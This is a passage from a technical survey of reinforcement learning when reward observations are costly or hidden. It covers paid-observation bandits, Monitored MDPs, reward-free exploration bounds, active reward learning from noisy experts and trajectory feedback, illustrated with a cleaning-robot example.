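where $z_t$ is 1 if it looks at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that the agent doesn't look at still count. The price $c$ plays the same role as the weight of 1,000 in Christiano's cost measure, but here the agent can weigh it directly against the reward it hopes to gain. The agent can look only at the reward for its current step.

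### What one look is worth

The simplest case is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and its choice doesn't affect what happens next. Suppose the cleaning robot has two ways to clean the office. It knows its usual method satisfies the inspector on 70% of nights. It has never tried the new method and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A success is worth 1, a failure 0, and an inspection costs 0.5.

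Given this starting belief, the robot's estimate of the new method's success rate is $(s+1)/(m+2)$ after $s$ successes in $m$ inspected tries. The estimate is 50% before the first try, 67% after one success in one try and 75% after two successes in two tries.

If the robot plans to pay for only one inspection, it gains nothing. Even after a success, its estimate of 67% is below 70%, so it goes back to its usual method whatever the inspector finds. An agent that judges each inspection separately will therefore never pay for one.

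But suppose the robot plans to inspect the new method once, and again if the first try succeeds. It will see two successes with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It then switches methods and expects to gain 0.05 on every remaining night. The first try costs 0.5 for the inspection and 0.2 in expected reward. The second costs 0.53 in total but happens only half the time, so the expected cost of the plan is 0.97. Over $n$ nights, the expected net gain is

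$$\frac{n-2}{60} - 0.97.$$

The plan breaks even at 60 nights and gains about 16 over 1,000 nights. The value of the first look thus depends on how many nights are left, whether the robot will look again, and how it will use the results.

To find the best plan, the robot would also have to consider plans that continue after a failure or keep checking after two successes. When rewards are 0 or 1, an agent's belief depends on how many successes and failures it has seen on each arm. Krueger and colleagues note that with $K$ arms and $n$ rounds, there are on the order of $n^{2K}$ possible beliefs. That is 100 million for two arms and 100 rounds, and $10^{48}$ for six arms and 10,000 rounds, the size of one of their test problems.

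In a bandit problem, however, the best plan puts all the looks first. If the agent doesn't look in one round, it enters the next with the same information and less time to use it, so a look that wasn't worth the price before still isn't.

### Rules for when to look

The difficulty is deciding when to stop. Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic, under which the agent pays for a look only if

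$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\hat L.$$

Here $\hat m$ estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change which arm the agent considers best. $\hat L$ is the reward it expects to lose by sticking with its current favorite for all remaining rounds, and $\alpha$ sets how willing it is to pay. For the robot, taking $\hat m$ as 2 makes the left side 1. If the robot never looked again, it would lose an average of 0.045 a night, or 4.5 over 100 nights, so with $\alpha = 1$ it pays for the inspection.

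In tests on bandits with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50 per look, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance held up better when the price changed. Some alternatives ignored the price, including one that looked with probability $1/t$ in round $t$.

When actions affect later states, some rewards are never worth paying to see. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being in that position can't affect how anyone should play. The agent can see where its actions lead without paying, so it may do best to learn the layout of its environment first, and then pay to see only the rewards that could affect a decision.

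For these tasks, the simplest rule is to look at the reward for each action in each state the first $N$ times it occurs. Krueger and colleagues chose $N$ by simulating different values in environments drawn from the agent's beliefs. They also tried setting a separate number for each state and action,

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k\,E\,V(s,a)}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $V(s,a)$ is how much the agent would gain per episode from knowing this reward, and $k$ is a constant. If knowing the reward for cleaning under the desks would add 0.02 a night, 500 nights remain and $c$ is 0.5, the robot pays for 20 looks with $k = 1$. It pays for none in a state it can't avoid.

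This formula worked better than choosing $N$ by simulation in a Y-shaped corridor where only the two states at the ends of the fork were worth looking at. Simulation worked better in a straight corridor and a small grid, where the formula earned more reward but spent too much on looking. In the straight corridor, an agent that never looked did remarkably well at the higher of two prices. The researchers caution that these tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

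### Searching through possible futures

Schulze and Evans replaced such rules with a search. They treat the agent's belief as part of the state, so observing the reward is an action that can change the belief. There are too many possible beliefs to examine them all, so they use Monte Carlo tree search to examine a sample. The search repeatedly draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs and simulates a future in it, then averages the results for each available action. With unlimited simulations, it finds the best plan.

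BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this kind, almost never paid to see the reward. Seeing a reward is worth paying for only if the agent later acts on what it learned, but BAMCP completed each simulated future with a simple policy that had learned only from real rewards. Even if an arm succeeded ten times out of ten in simulation, this policy was just as likely to pick the other arm. Seeing rewards therefore seemed worthless, so the agent didn't pay to see them, and the policy got no real rewards to learn from.

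Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, also trains this policy on the rewards it sees within each simulation. They tested both algorithms on two arms with success rates of 20% and 80%, with a penalty of 0.5 per look. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that knew the better arm in advance but still took the penalty for three looks. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With 12 rounds, BAMCP++ also did poorly. A look is still worthwhile with 12 rounds, but only if the agent makes no mistakes afterward, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

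The next tests used 25 random tasks with five states each, and corridors with a single fork. In the late-fork corridor, the agent makes its only real choice at the end, so it should look only there. In the early-fork corridor, it chooses at the start and every later reward matters. The table shows average returns after subtracting the cost of looks:

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First $N$ visits |
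|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and the shorter fork tasks, but it fell well behind on the longest fork task. That task had 250 steps, so BAMCP++ had many more possible futures to consider with the same number of simulations. Looking at the reward on the first $N$ visits did well partly because the rewards in these tasks were about equally noisy, so one value of $N$ suited them all.

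### An environment and a monitor

In active reinforcement learning, a look always works and always costs the same. A real robot may find that the inspector is out, that a sensor covers only one room, or that it has to switch the sensor on first. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe such cases with two linked decision processes:

- The environment has a state $s^e$, an action $a^e$ and a reward $r^e$, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.
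- The monitor has a state $s^m$, such as whether the sensor is on, an action $a^m$, such as asking for a score, and a reward $r^m$, which is negative if monitoring costs something. What the agent does in the environment can change the monitor's state, as when the robot flips a switch.
- The monitor function $M$ determines what the agent sees of the environment reward, $o = M(r^e, s^m, a^m)$. This is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that no reward is visible.

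The agent tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, although it sees $o$ instead of $r^e$. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which $a^m$ is the choice of whether to look at $r^e$, and looking always reveals it and gives a monitor reward of $-c$.

The monitor affects the reward the agent sees, but not how well the agent has done. For example, spilling water is just as bad when the owner is out. The agent can therefore learn an action's reward while someone is watching and use it when nobody is.

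Parisi and colleagues tested different ways of handling ⊥ on three small grids. An agent that treated ⊥ as zero asked for monitoring only when it was about to earn a positive reward, and walked unmonitored through cells with a penalty of 10. An agent that skipped its updates whenever it saw ⊥ learned to act well only under monitoring, so it kept giving up reward to be monitored. Only one agent found the best policy on all three grids. It kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each environment state and action, and used that average whenever it saw ⊥.

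They prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, this last method converges to the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other. Every environment reward must be visible under some setting of the monitor, and any number the monitor shows must be the true reward. This last condition rules out the tampering that worried Christiano.

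### Why optimism fails

The proof also assumes that the agent explores enough, but optimism, one of the most common ways of exploring, fails when rewards are hidden. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is very good, tries it, and reduces its estimate if the reward is lower than expected.

In later work on exploration, Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button that turns the monitor on, which has a cost. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, and the agent begins by assuming that both are worth 1:

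1. The left coin is closer, so discounting makes it look better than the right one. Pushing the button looks like a waste, because it costs something and the agent's plan treats both coins as already worth 1.
2. The agent takes the left coin. It earns 0.1 but sees only ⊥.
3. Nothing has contradicted its estimate, so it takes the left coin again, and does the same in every later episode.

If the reward had been visible, the agent would have lowered its estimate and tried the right coin. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing the button first. Even if every step had a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent would take the small one, because that ends the penalties sooner.

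Thompson sampling, another standard method, fails for a similar reason. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. Because it treats that environment as known, it has no reason to look at the reward. Schulze and Evans point out that a simple Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also learns to avoid looking, because looking lowers the value of every action by exactly $c$.

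### Exploring without relying on the reward

Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from the estimated reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including the monitor's actions and states. At step $t$, it finds the least-visited pair, with count $N_{\min}$, and explores if

$$\frac{\log t}{N_{\min}} > \bar\beta,$$

where $\bar\beta$ is a fixed threshold. To explore, it heads for that pair and takes the action. Otherwise it does whatever currently seems to earn the most reward. With $\bar\beta = 1$, the agent keeps exploring until it has tried every pair at least 10 times by step 10,000, and at least 14 times by step 1,000,000.

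The agent learns a separate value function for each state-action pair, with a reward of 1 for reaching that pair, and uses it to find its way there. The agent can always see whether it has arrived, so a hidden environment reward doesn't interfere with this learning. In the corridor, the agent eventually pushes the button because it has tried that action too few times, even though pushing it looks like a bad move.

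The expected fraction of time it spends exploring is less than

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta}+1\right),$$

where $D$ bounds the expected number of steps needed to reach any pair. With 100 pairs, $D = 20$ and $\bar\beta = 1$, that is about 3% after a million steps. The fraction shrinks toward zero while the number of visits to every pair keeps growing, so the agent converges to the best policy under the same conditions as before.

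The experiments used several grids and five monitors. One monitor hid nonzero rewards at random half the time, while another revealed them only after the agent had carried out a sequence of penalized actions in the right order. Over 100 runs of each test, directed exploration was the only method that usually found the best policy in every combination of grid and monitor. Pure optimism worked best when every reward was visible and actions had predictable results, but it failed even when rewards were just hidden at random.

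### Rewards that can never be seen

Directed exploration needs every reward to be visible somewhere, and it explores unimportant actions as much as important ones. The 2025 algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* addresses both problems. It learns a model of the environment and the monitor from experience and plans with it. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to each estimated reward, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that reward, so the agent seeks out rewards it has rarely seen.

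If a reward can never be seen, $N$ stays at zero and the bonus would attract the agent forever. The algorithm therefore treats any unseen reward as the worst possible. But this could also keep the agent away from rewards it would see with more effort.

To prevent that, the algorithm sets aside some episodes for observation. In these, the agent earns an artificial reward for making a hidden reward visible. If it has tried an action $n$ times and seen only ⊥, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing a number next time is

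$$1 - e^{-b/n},$$

where $b$ sets the level of confidence. With $b = 3$, the estimate is 26% after 10 tries and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. In practice, the number of observation episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

An agent can't tell apart two environments that differ only in rewards it can never see. The algorithm therefore aims for the policy that does best in the worst of these environments, called the minimax-optimal policy. It comes with the first bound on learning time for monitored decision processes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of this standard at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that number is at most

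$$\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{H}{(1-\gamma)^5}\cdot\frac{|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal S|}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If $\rho$ falls from 100% to 5%, the bound becomes 20 times as large. The paper also proves that, at least for bandits, this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. As an estimate of training time, though, the bound is of little use, since $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is 10 billion for a discount factor of 0.99.

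In one test, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the monitor never showed. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time. Directed exploration kept visiting them because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and it never observed a reward that could correct them. It can also learn to avoid them if its initial estimates are pessimistic. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five, with some of its settings tuned by hand for each environment. Giving it advance knowledge of how the monitor worked reduced its learning time by an average of 30% in the 5% test.

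The drawback of this caution is that a cleaning robot might stay out of any room the inspector never enters, however dirty the room is.

### From grids to neural networks

A robot could instead infer that dirt is as bad in one room as in another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants. Its grid is only 10 cells wide, but the possible arrangements of robot and plants give more than $10^{21}$ states, too many to store in a table. The robot trains a neural network to predict rewards, using only the visible ones, and learns its policy from the predictions.

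When the robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step, it learned a nearly optimal policy and soon stopped asking. It decided when to ask through random exploration, which decreased over time. Directed exploration and the model-based algorithm both rely on counting visits to each state, which helps little when most states never recur.

In the next test, monitoring covered only the left half of the room. No algorithm can be sure of the best policy in this setting, because it might in principle be better not to water plants on the right. Yet the robot watered plants about equally well on both sides, and the predictor's squared error on the right was 1.004 times that on the left.

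The researchers then added cacti, which carry a penalty for watering, but only on the unmonitored side. The robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants, although they looked different. To make it more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward predictors, repeatedly drew 10 at random, and improved the policy against whichever gave it the lowest reward. In this test, the robot could see the results of watering plants and cacti on the left, and the right side also held unfamiliar plants. With a single predictor, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered that type about 80% less, and watered ordinary plants slightly more often than before. That is an improvement if the unfamiliar plants are like cacti, but the robot will also neglect any that need water.

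## How many rewards must be seen

The cleaning robot learns something about how the office behaves every night it works, but it learns what its owner wants only from inspections. Christiano's measure weighted episodes and labels separately, and theorists have since worked out how many of each an agent needs, at least for small or simple problems.

### The best number of looks

In a bandit problem, the reward is the only thing to learn. Suppose an agent makes $T$ decisions and pays $c$ for each of $n$ looks at the reward. An average of $n$ noisy scores has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so an agent that relies on it might lose about $1/\sqrt n$ per decision. Its total cost is then roughly

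$$C(n) = cn + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

One more look adds $c$ to the first term and takes about $T/(2n^{3/2})$ off the second. These balance at

$$n = \left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With a million decisions, the agent should look about 6,300 times if each look costs 1, for a total cost of 18,900. If each look costs 1,000, it should look only 63 times, and the total rises to 189,000. Raising the cost of a look a thousandfold divides the best number of looks by 100 and multiplies the total cost by 10. The formula also shows when a label budget is too small. For the same million decisions, 100 looks is the best number only if each costs about 500. If they cost less, the agent should use more looks.

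At the best $n$, the total cost is about $1.9\,c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Standard bandit algorithms that see every reward for free have losses that grow only as $\sqrt T$. For a million decisions, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) turns this calculation into a theorem. A bandit algorithm that loses at most $G\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds sees the first $n$ rewards and then continues without any. If its average loss per round is no worse after the looks stop, the total is at most $cn + TG/\sqrt n$, which is smallest at $n = (TG/2c)^{2/3}$. For a standard optimistic algorithm with $k$ arms, the paper uses $G = 8\sqrt{k\log(Tk/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With two arms and $\delta = 5\%$, $G$ is about 47, which raises the number of looks from 6,300 to about 82,000.

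No algorithm can improve on the exponents in the worst case. Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, studied an agent that can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it didn't choose, while an adversary sets the rewards. They proved that its regret, including the price of the looks, is at most on the order of

$$(c\,k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt T\,\ln k,$$

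and that only the logarithmic factors leave room for improvement. Tucker and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for an agent that can look only at the arm it chose.

The proof uses coins. Every coin comes up heads half the time except one, which comes up heads slightly more often. The agent earns 1 for each head, and each look at a result subtracts 1 from its total. With a million flips, the hardest case is when the better coin comes up heads about 50.5% of the time. After 10,000 looks at one coin, the typical error is still half a percentage point, as large as the difference the agent is trying to detect. The agent therefore loses thousands either way, 10,000 from those looks or about 5,000 in missed heads if it settles for an ordinary coin over the million flips.

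### When the answer is obvious sooner

Most choices are easier than that. If the best arm beats another by $\Delta$ on average, the agent must see on the order of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ rewards over $T$ decisions to be confident of it, and *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a lower bound of this form for each inferior arm. For a million decisions, that is about 350 rewards if the gap is 0.2 and 138,000 if it is 0.01. If seeing each reward carries a penalty of 1, the smaller gap isn't worth resolving, because choosing the wrong arm every time would lose only 10,000.

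An agent doesn't know the gap in advance, so it needs a rule for stopping. Tucker and colleagues propose that it keep an upper bound $\Phi$ on its loss per round and pay for a look only if

$$(T - t)\left(\Phi_{\text{now}} - \Phi_{\text{after the look}}\right) > c.$$

In simulations with two arms, they compared this rule with Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic. The heuristic stopped observing rewards earlier but was much more likely to settle on the worse arm. That did little harm when the gap between the arms was small or the run was short, but the new rule did better when the gap was larger or the run was longer.

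The new rule can also take the situation into account, so that the agent observes rewards in unfamiliar cases but not in familiar ones. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose one of 20 news articles for each visitor. It did as well as a regression model trained on all the data with no penalty for observing rewards. An agent that observed a fixed number of rewards at the start did poorly because it observed more than it needed.

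*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives algorithms for both easy and adversarial problems of this kind. If each situation is a list of $d$ numbers, the algorithms' regret against an adversary is at most on the order of $(ckd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the rewards follow a fixed pattern with a clear best arm in every situation, the regret grows only as $\log T$ or a power of $\log T$. The proofs assume that the learner knows exactly how often each situation occurs.

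### Exploring before there is a reward

When actions affect later states, the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities $P$. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many episodes this takes if the agent sees no rewards at all while it explores. Afterward, somebody gives it a reward function, and it has to find a good policy without collecting any more data. Their algorithm has four steps:

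1. For every state and every step of the episode, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that earn this reward, and have them act at random once they arrive so that they try every action there.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection and store the episodes.
3. Estimate $P$ by counting how often each action led from one state to another.
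4. When a reward function arrives, compute a good policy for it using the estimated $P$.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't learn much about them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with at least a small probability $\delta$, and prove that the agent can ignore the rest. They set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best one. Suppose a small office has 100 states and 20 steps per night, each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the owner accepts a shortfall of 1 point. Then $\delta$ is 1/80,000. There are 2,000 combinations of state and step, and the agent can lose at most 20 points in each. Even if none of them were significant, ignoring them all would lower the expected total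 by at most 2,000 × 20/80,000 = 0.5 points.

The number of episodes the algorithm needs grows as

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. They compare this with $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ for an agent that has its reward from the start, so preparing for every possible reward takes $S$ times as many episodes.

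The extra factor arises because the agent has to know in much more detail where each action leads. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If half of those states, chosen before the agent collects its data, carry a reward of 1, the agent's estimate of the action's average reward has a typical error of 0.005. If an adversary chooses the states after seeing the data, it can pick exactly those that came up more often than expected, which raises the error to about 0.04. This larger error grows with the square root of the number of possible next states, so reducing it to a given level takes a number of episodes proportional to $S$. The lower-bound proof places many copies of this problem in one environment, so the agent has to learn the probabilities accurately in every copy.

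### A short list costs less

The cleaning robot only has to learn one reward, or a few if its owner might change their mind, rather than please every possible owner. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could learn faster if the reward was fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can. Their agent pretends that every reward is zero and gives itself a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, or for actions that lead toward such actions. After exploration, each of $M$ tasks supplies a sampled reward for every stored step. The agent finds good policies for all $M$ tasks after a number of episodes on the order of

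$$\frac{H^5 S A \log M}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $S^2$ has become $S$, and each additional task adds very little to the bound. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only triples $\log M$. The logarithm is unavoidable in their setting, where they prove a lower bound of $H^2SA\log M/\varepsilon^2$. The agent sees noisy samples of each reward rather than the function itself, so with enough tasks, the noise will mislead it about some of them.

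Later algorithms reduced the dependence on episode length. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) explores wherever its estimates of future rewards could be most wrong, instead of searching separately for a policy to reach each state. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Yan and colleagues first estimate how often different policies would visit each state, then choose the mixture of policies whose data will be most useful for learning later. For arbitrary rewards, their bound matches an earlier one by Ménard and colleagues.

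The table compares the leading terms of these bounds. The last column applies them to the small office, without constants or logarithms:

| Result | Rewards | Episodes | Small office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 128 billion |
| *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* | Any | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 6.4 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 320 million |
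| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed list | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.3 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed list | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.2 million |

These numbers are useful for comparing the bounds but not for planning a training run. For this office, the lower-order term in Jin and colleagues' bound, $S^4AH^7/\varepsilon$, is about $5\times10^{17}$, far larger than the main term.

The last row is the most encouraging for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues let the environment behave differently at each step of an episode. In this setting, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ is essentially the best possible rate even for an agent that knows its reward from the start. So in the worst case, hiding the reward during exploration adds almost nothing to the number of episodes the agent needs when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, which is close to the hope expressed in the 2016 proposal.

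But the guarantee covers only the agent's final policy. An agent that explores in this way ignores how well it is doing, so the robot might spend thousands of nights tipping chairs over to see where they land. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, those nights count toward its performance. Reward-free exploration therefore suits a simulator better than a real office.

### How many answers the reward takes

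The bounds on episodes don't limit the number of labels. Jin and colleagues assume that the agent receives the whole reward function after exploring, and Zhang and colleagues assume a sampled reward for every stored step. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is usually not the bottleneck, because an agent that has visited every significant state often enough to learn $P$ has also had enough chances to see the rewards there. This argument doesn't help when an expert must spend time providing each reward.

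Still, a reward function is much simpler than an environment. The small office has 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, which makes 8,000 combinations. If an expert could give the exact reward for any combination, 8,000 answers would be enough to specify the reward function, even if it took millions of episodes to learn how the office works.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, worked out how many answers an agent needs if the expert makes mistakes and the reward follows a pattern. The expert looks at a single action in a single state and calls it good or bad. The agent proceeds as follows:

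1. It explores without rewards and stores every step.
2. It considers all the reward patterns it thinks possible, and looks for pairs of patterns that nearly agree on every step already on its list of questions. It then adds the stored step on which such a pair disagrees most, and repeats this until the list is long enough.
3. The expert answers the whole list.
4. The agent fits a pattern to the answers and treats an action as good if the fitted chance of the answer "good" is above one half.
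5. It plans a policy using this reward and the stored data.

Step 2 doesn't use the expert's answers, so the agent can prepare all its questions in advance and the expert can answer them in one sitting. For each step of the episode, write $f(s,a)$ for the chance that the expert calls action $a$ in state $s$ good. The number of questions is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H\,\dim(\mathcal F)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

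leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of patterns the agent considers possible, and $\dim(\mathcal F)$ measures how complicated it is. Part of this measure, the eluder dimension, is based on how many questions in a row can each have an answer that the earlier ones leave open. $\Delta$ is now the expert's margin, which means that $f$ is always more than $\Delta$ away from one half. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3.

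This bound doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the target accuracy $\varepsilon$. Once the agent's estimate of $f$ is within the margin, rounding it to good or bad gives exactly the right reward, and more answers wouldn't improve it. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes up to four times as many episodes but no extra questions. According to Kong and Yang, standard algorithms need a number of reward observations that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The coins in Tucker and colleagues' lower bound are hard because the adversary can set their average rewards arbitrarily close together, so the agent never reaches a point where rounding gives the right answer.

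The result assumes that the reward is either good or bad, although Kong and Yang say their method extends to rewards with several evenly spaced levels. It also assumes that the true $f$ is one of the patterns in $\mathcal F$, and that $\mathcal F$ is simple. For example, when $f$ is a linear or logistic function of $d$ known features of the situation, $\dim(\mathcal F)$ is at most proportional to $d$.

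For the small office, with ten features and a margin of 0.3, the bound is about 22,000 questions, again without constants or logarithms. If the expert's margin were only 0.05, it would be 800,000. The bound is useful when the reward depends on a few features like this. It is loose when the reward follows no pattern, so that each of the 400 combinations of state and action needs its own number at each step. The formula then gives 36 million questions at a margin of 0.3, but the agent could instead ask about each of the 8,000 entries 67 times and take the majority answer, which is about 536,000 questions. If the answers are independent and right 80% of the time, this would get every entry right with a probability of at least 95%.

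The method for linear environments also has to generalize the reward to states the agent hasn't visited, which requires the further assumption that the features are never negative. The bound on questions stays the same, but the bound on episodes includes a factor of $d^5$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* mentions a result that needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled episodes in another linear setting. Such bounds don't depend on the number of states, so they are more relevant to large problems. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reaches the conclusion in its title for linear environments.

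Asking the expert about stored steps also avoids a problem in monitored decision processes, where an agent that does not see a reward has to go back and earn it again. But the expert must be able to judge single actions, and learning from one score for the whole night requires different methods.

### Labeling exploration afterward

Kong and Yang tested their method in a small simulated environment where the reward was a linear function of known features. The agent explored without rewards, and a simulated teacher then answered questions about the stored steps. The agent needed about 70 answers to find a policy within 0.02 of the best if it chose its questions, and about 200 if it didn't. With a margin of 0.05, it came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 2,000 steps and 150 answers, or about one answer for every 13 steps.

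The teacher's reliability mattered as much as the theory predicts. With the same number of answers, the average shortfall was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02, 0.02 for a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1. The agent learned from all of these teachers, even though they could be wrong nearly half the time on the hardest questions.

This tests the theory under its own assumptions, since the agent knew which features determined the reward. Kong and Yang left tests with neural networks to others, but they cite 2021 work by Lee and colleagues in which agents learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 queries over about a million steps. That ratio is much lower than one in 13, but it comes with no guarantee.

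### Proxies, biased experts and neural networks

None of these bounds includes a proxy reward. The calculation for bandits gives a rough idea of how much one could save. Suppose the agent uses looks only to correct a proxy, and this multiplies the variance of its estimate by $v$. The remaining error then costs $T\sqrt{v/n}$, and the best number of looks becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{T\sqrt v}{2c}\right)^{2/3},$$

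which is $v^{1/3}$ times the original number. A proxy that removes 81% of the variance thus reduces the best number of looks by only 43%, from 6,300 to about 3,600. The total cost falls by the same percentage. To reduce both by 90%, the proxy would have to remove 99.9% of the variance. This assumes that the agent keeps checking the proxy at random, and that training doesn't make the proxy worse.

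Kong and Yang allow the expert to make mistakes, but only random ones. Their theory defines an action as good if the expert would call it good more than half the time, so an expert who makes the same mistake every time, like an inspector who never looks under the rug, can still have a large margin. The bound also requires the expert's answers to be independent, but a real expert who misjudges something once will probably misjudge it again.

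Most of the theory does not cover large neural networks. Kong and Yang list a bounded eluder dimension only for linear functions, their close relatives, and polynomials of limited degree. Chen and colleagues write that sharp and complete results on how much data reinforcement learning needs exist only in relatively basic settings. A language model has far too many possible prompts for a bound that grows with $S$ to be useful. When an episode is a single prompt and response, there are no transition probabilities to learn, so nearly all the difficulty is in learning the reward.

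## Learning from one total score per episode

When the cleaning robot's inspector gives one number for the whole night, the robot has to work out what each action contributed. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies the standard version of this problem, in which the agent knows every state it visited and every action it took but sees only the sum of its rewards. The paper argues that more detailed feedback is often unrealistic. A person may refuse to rate every moment of a drive, and someone asked many questions about a website may lose patience and rate the site lower.

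Their agent gets a total for every episode. If the expert scores only some of them, the others still help with the transition probabilities.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose the robot has only two actions, A and B, and each always earns the same reward. One night it takes A three times and B once, and scores 5. The next night it takes A once and B three times, and scores 7. Then

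$$3A + B = 5, \qquad A + 3B = 7,$$

so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2.

If the robot had taken each action twice every night, it would have scored 6 every time and learned only that the rewards for A and B add up to 3. It could then predict the score for any night with equal numbers of A and B, but it couldn't decide whether to do more of one and less of the other.

With noisy scores and many actions, least squares finds the rewards that fit best. Let $d_i$ list how often the agent took each action in each state during episode $i$, and let $R_i$ be the total. The estimate is

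$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i d_i R_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that keeps the estimate stable when the data leave some rewards undetermined. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true rewards $r$ lie in the confidence set

$$(r-\hat r)^\top M\,(r-\hat r) \le \beta^2.$$

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, $\beta$ is on the order of $\sqrt{SAH}$, ignoring logarithms. The set is narrow for combinations of rewards that the totals determine closely and wide for the rest. If a policy's expected counts are $d$, its predicted total is off by at most $\beta\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1}d}$. After the two nights above, leaving out $\lambda$, the square root is 0.71 for an even mix of actions, 1 for either mix the robot has tried, and 1.58 for taking only action A.

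### Acting on uncertain rewards

An optimistic agent would choose the policy with the highest predicted total plus this margin of error. If it knows the transition probabilities, its regret over $K$ episodes is at most on the order of $SAH\sqrt K$. But finding that policy is computationally hard in general. The margin depends on the whole episode's mix of actions, so the agent can't split it into separate bonuses and plan one step at a time.

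Thompson sampling avoids this, because the agent only has to plan for one randomly drawn set of rewards. It fails to look at rewards when looking is penalized, but that doesn't matter here, since the agent receives the total score whatever it does.

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, Efroni and colleagues combine the two approaches, using Thompson sampling for the rewards and optimism for the transitions. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

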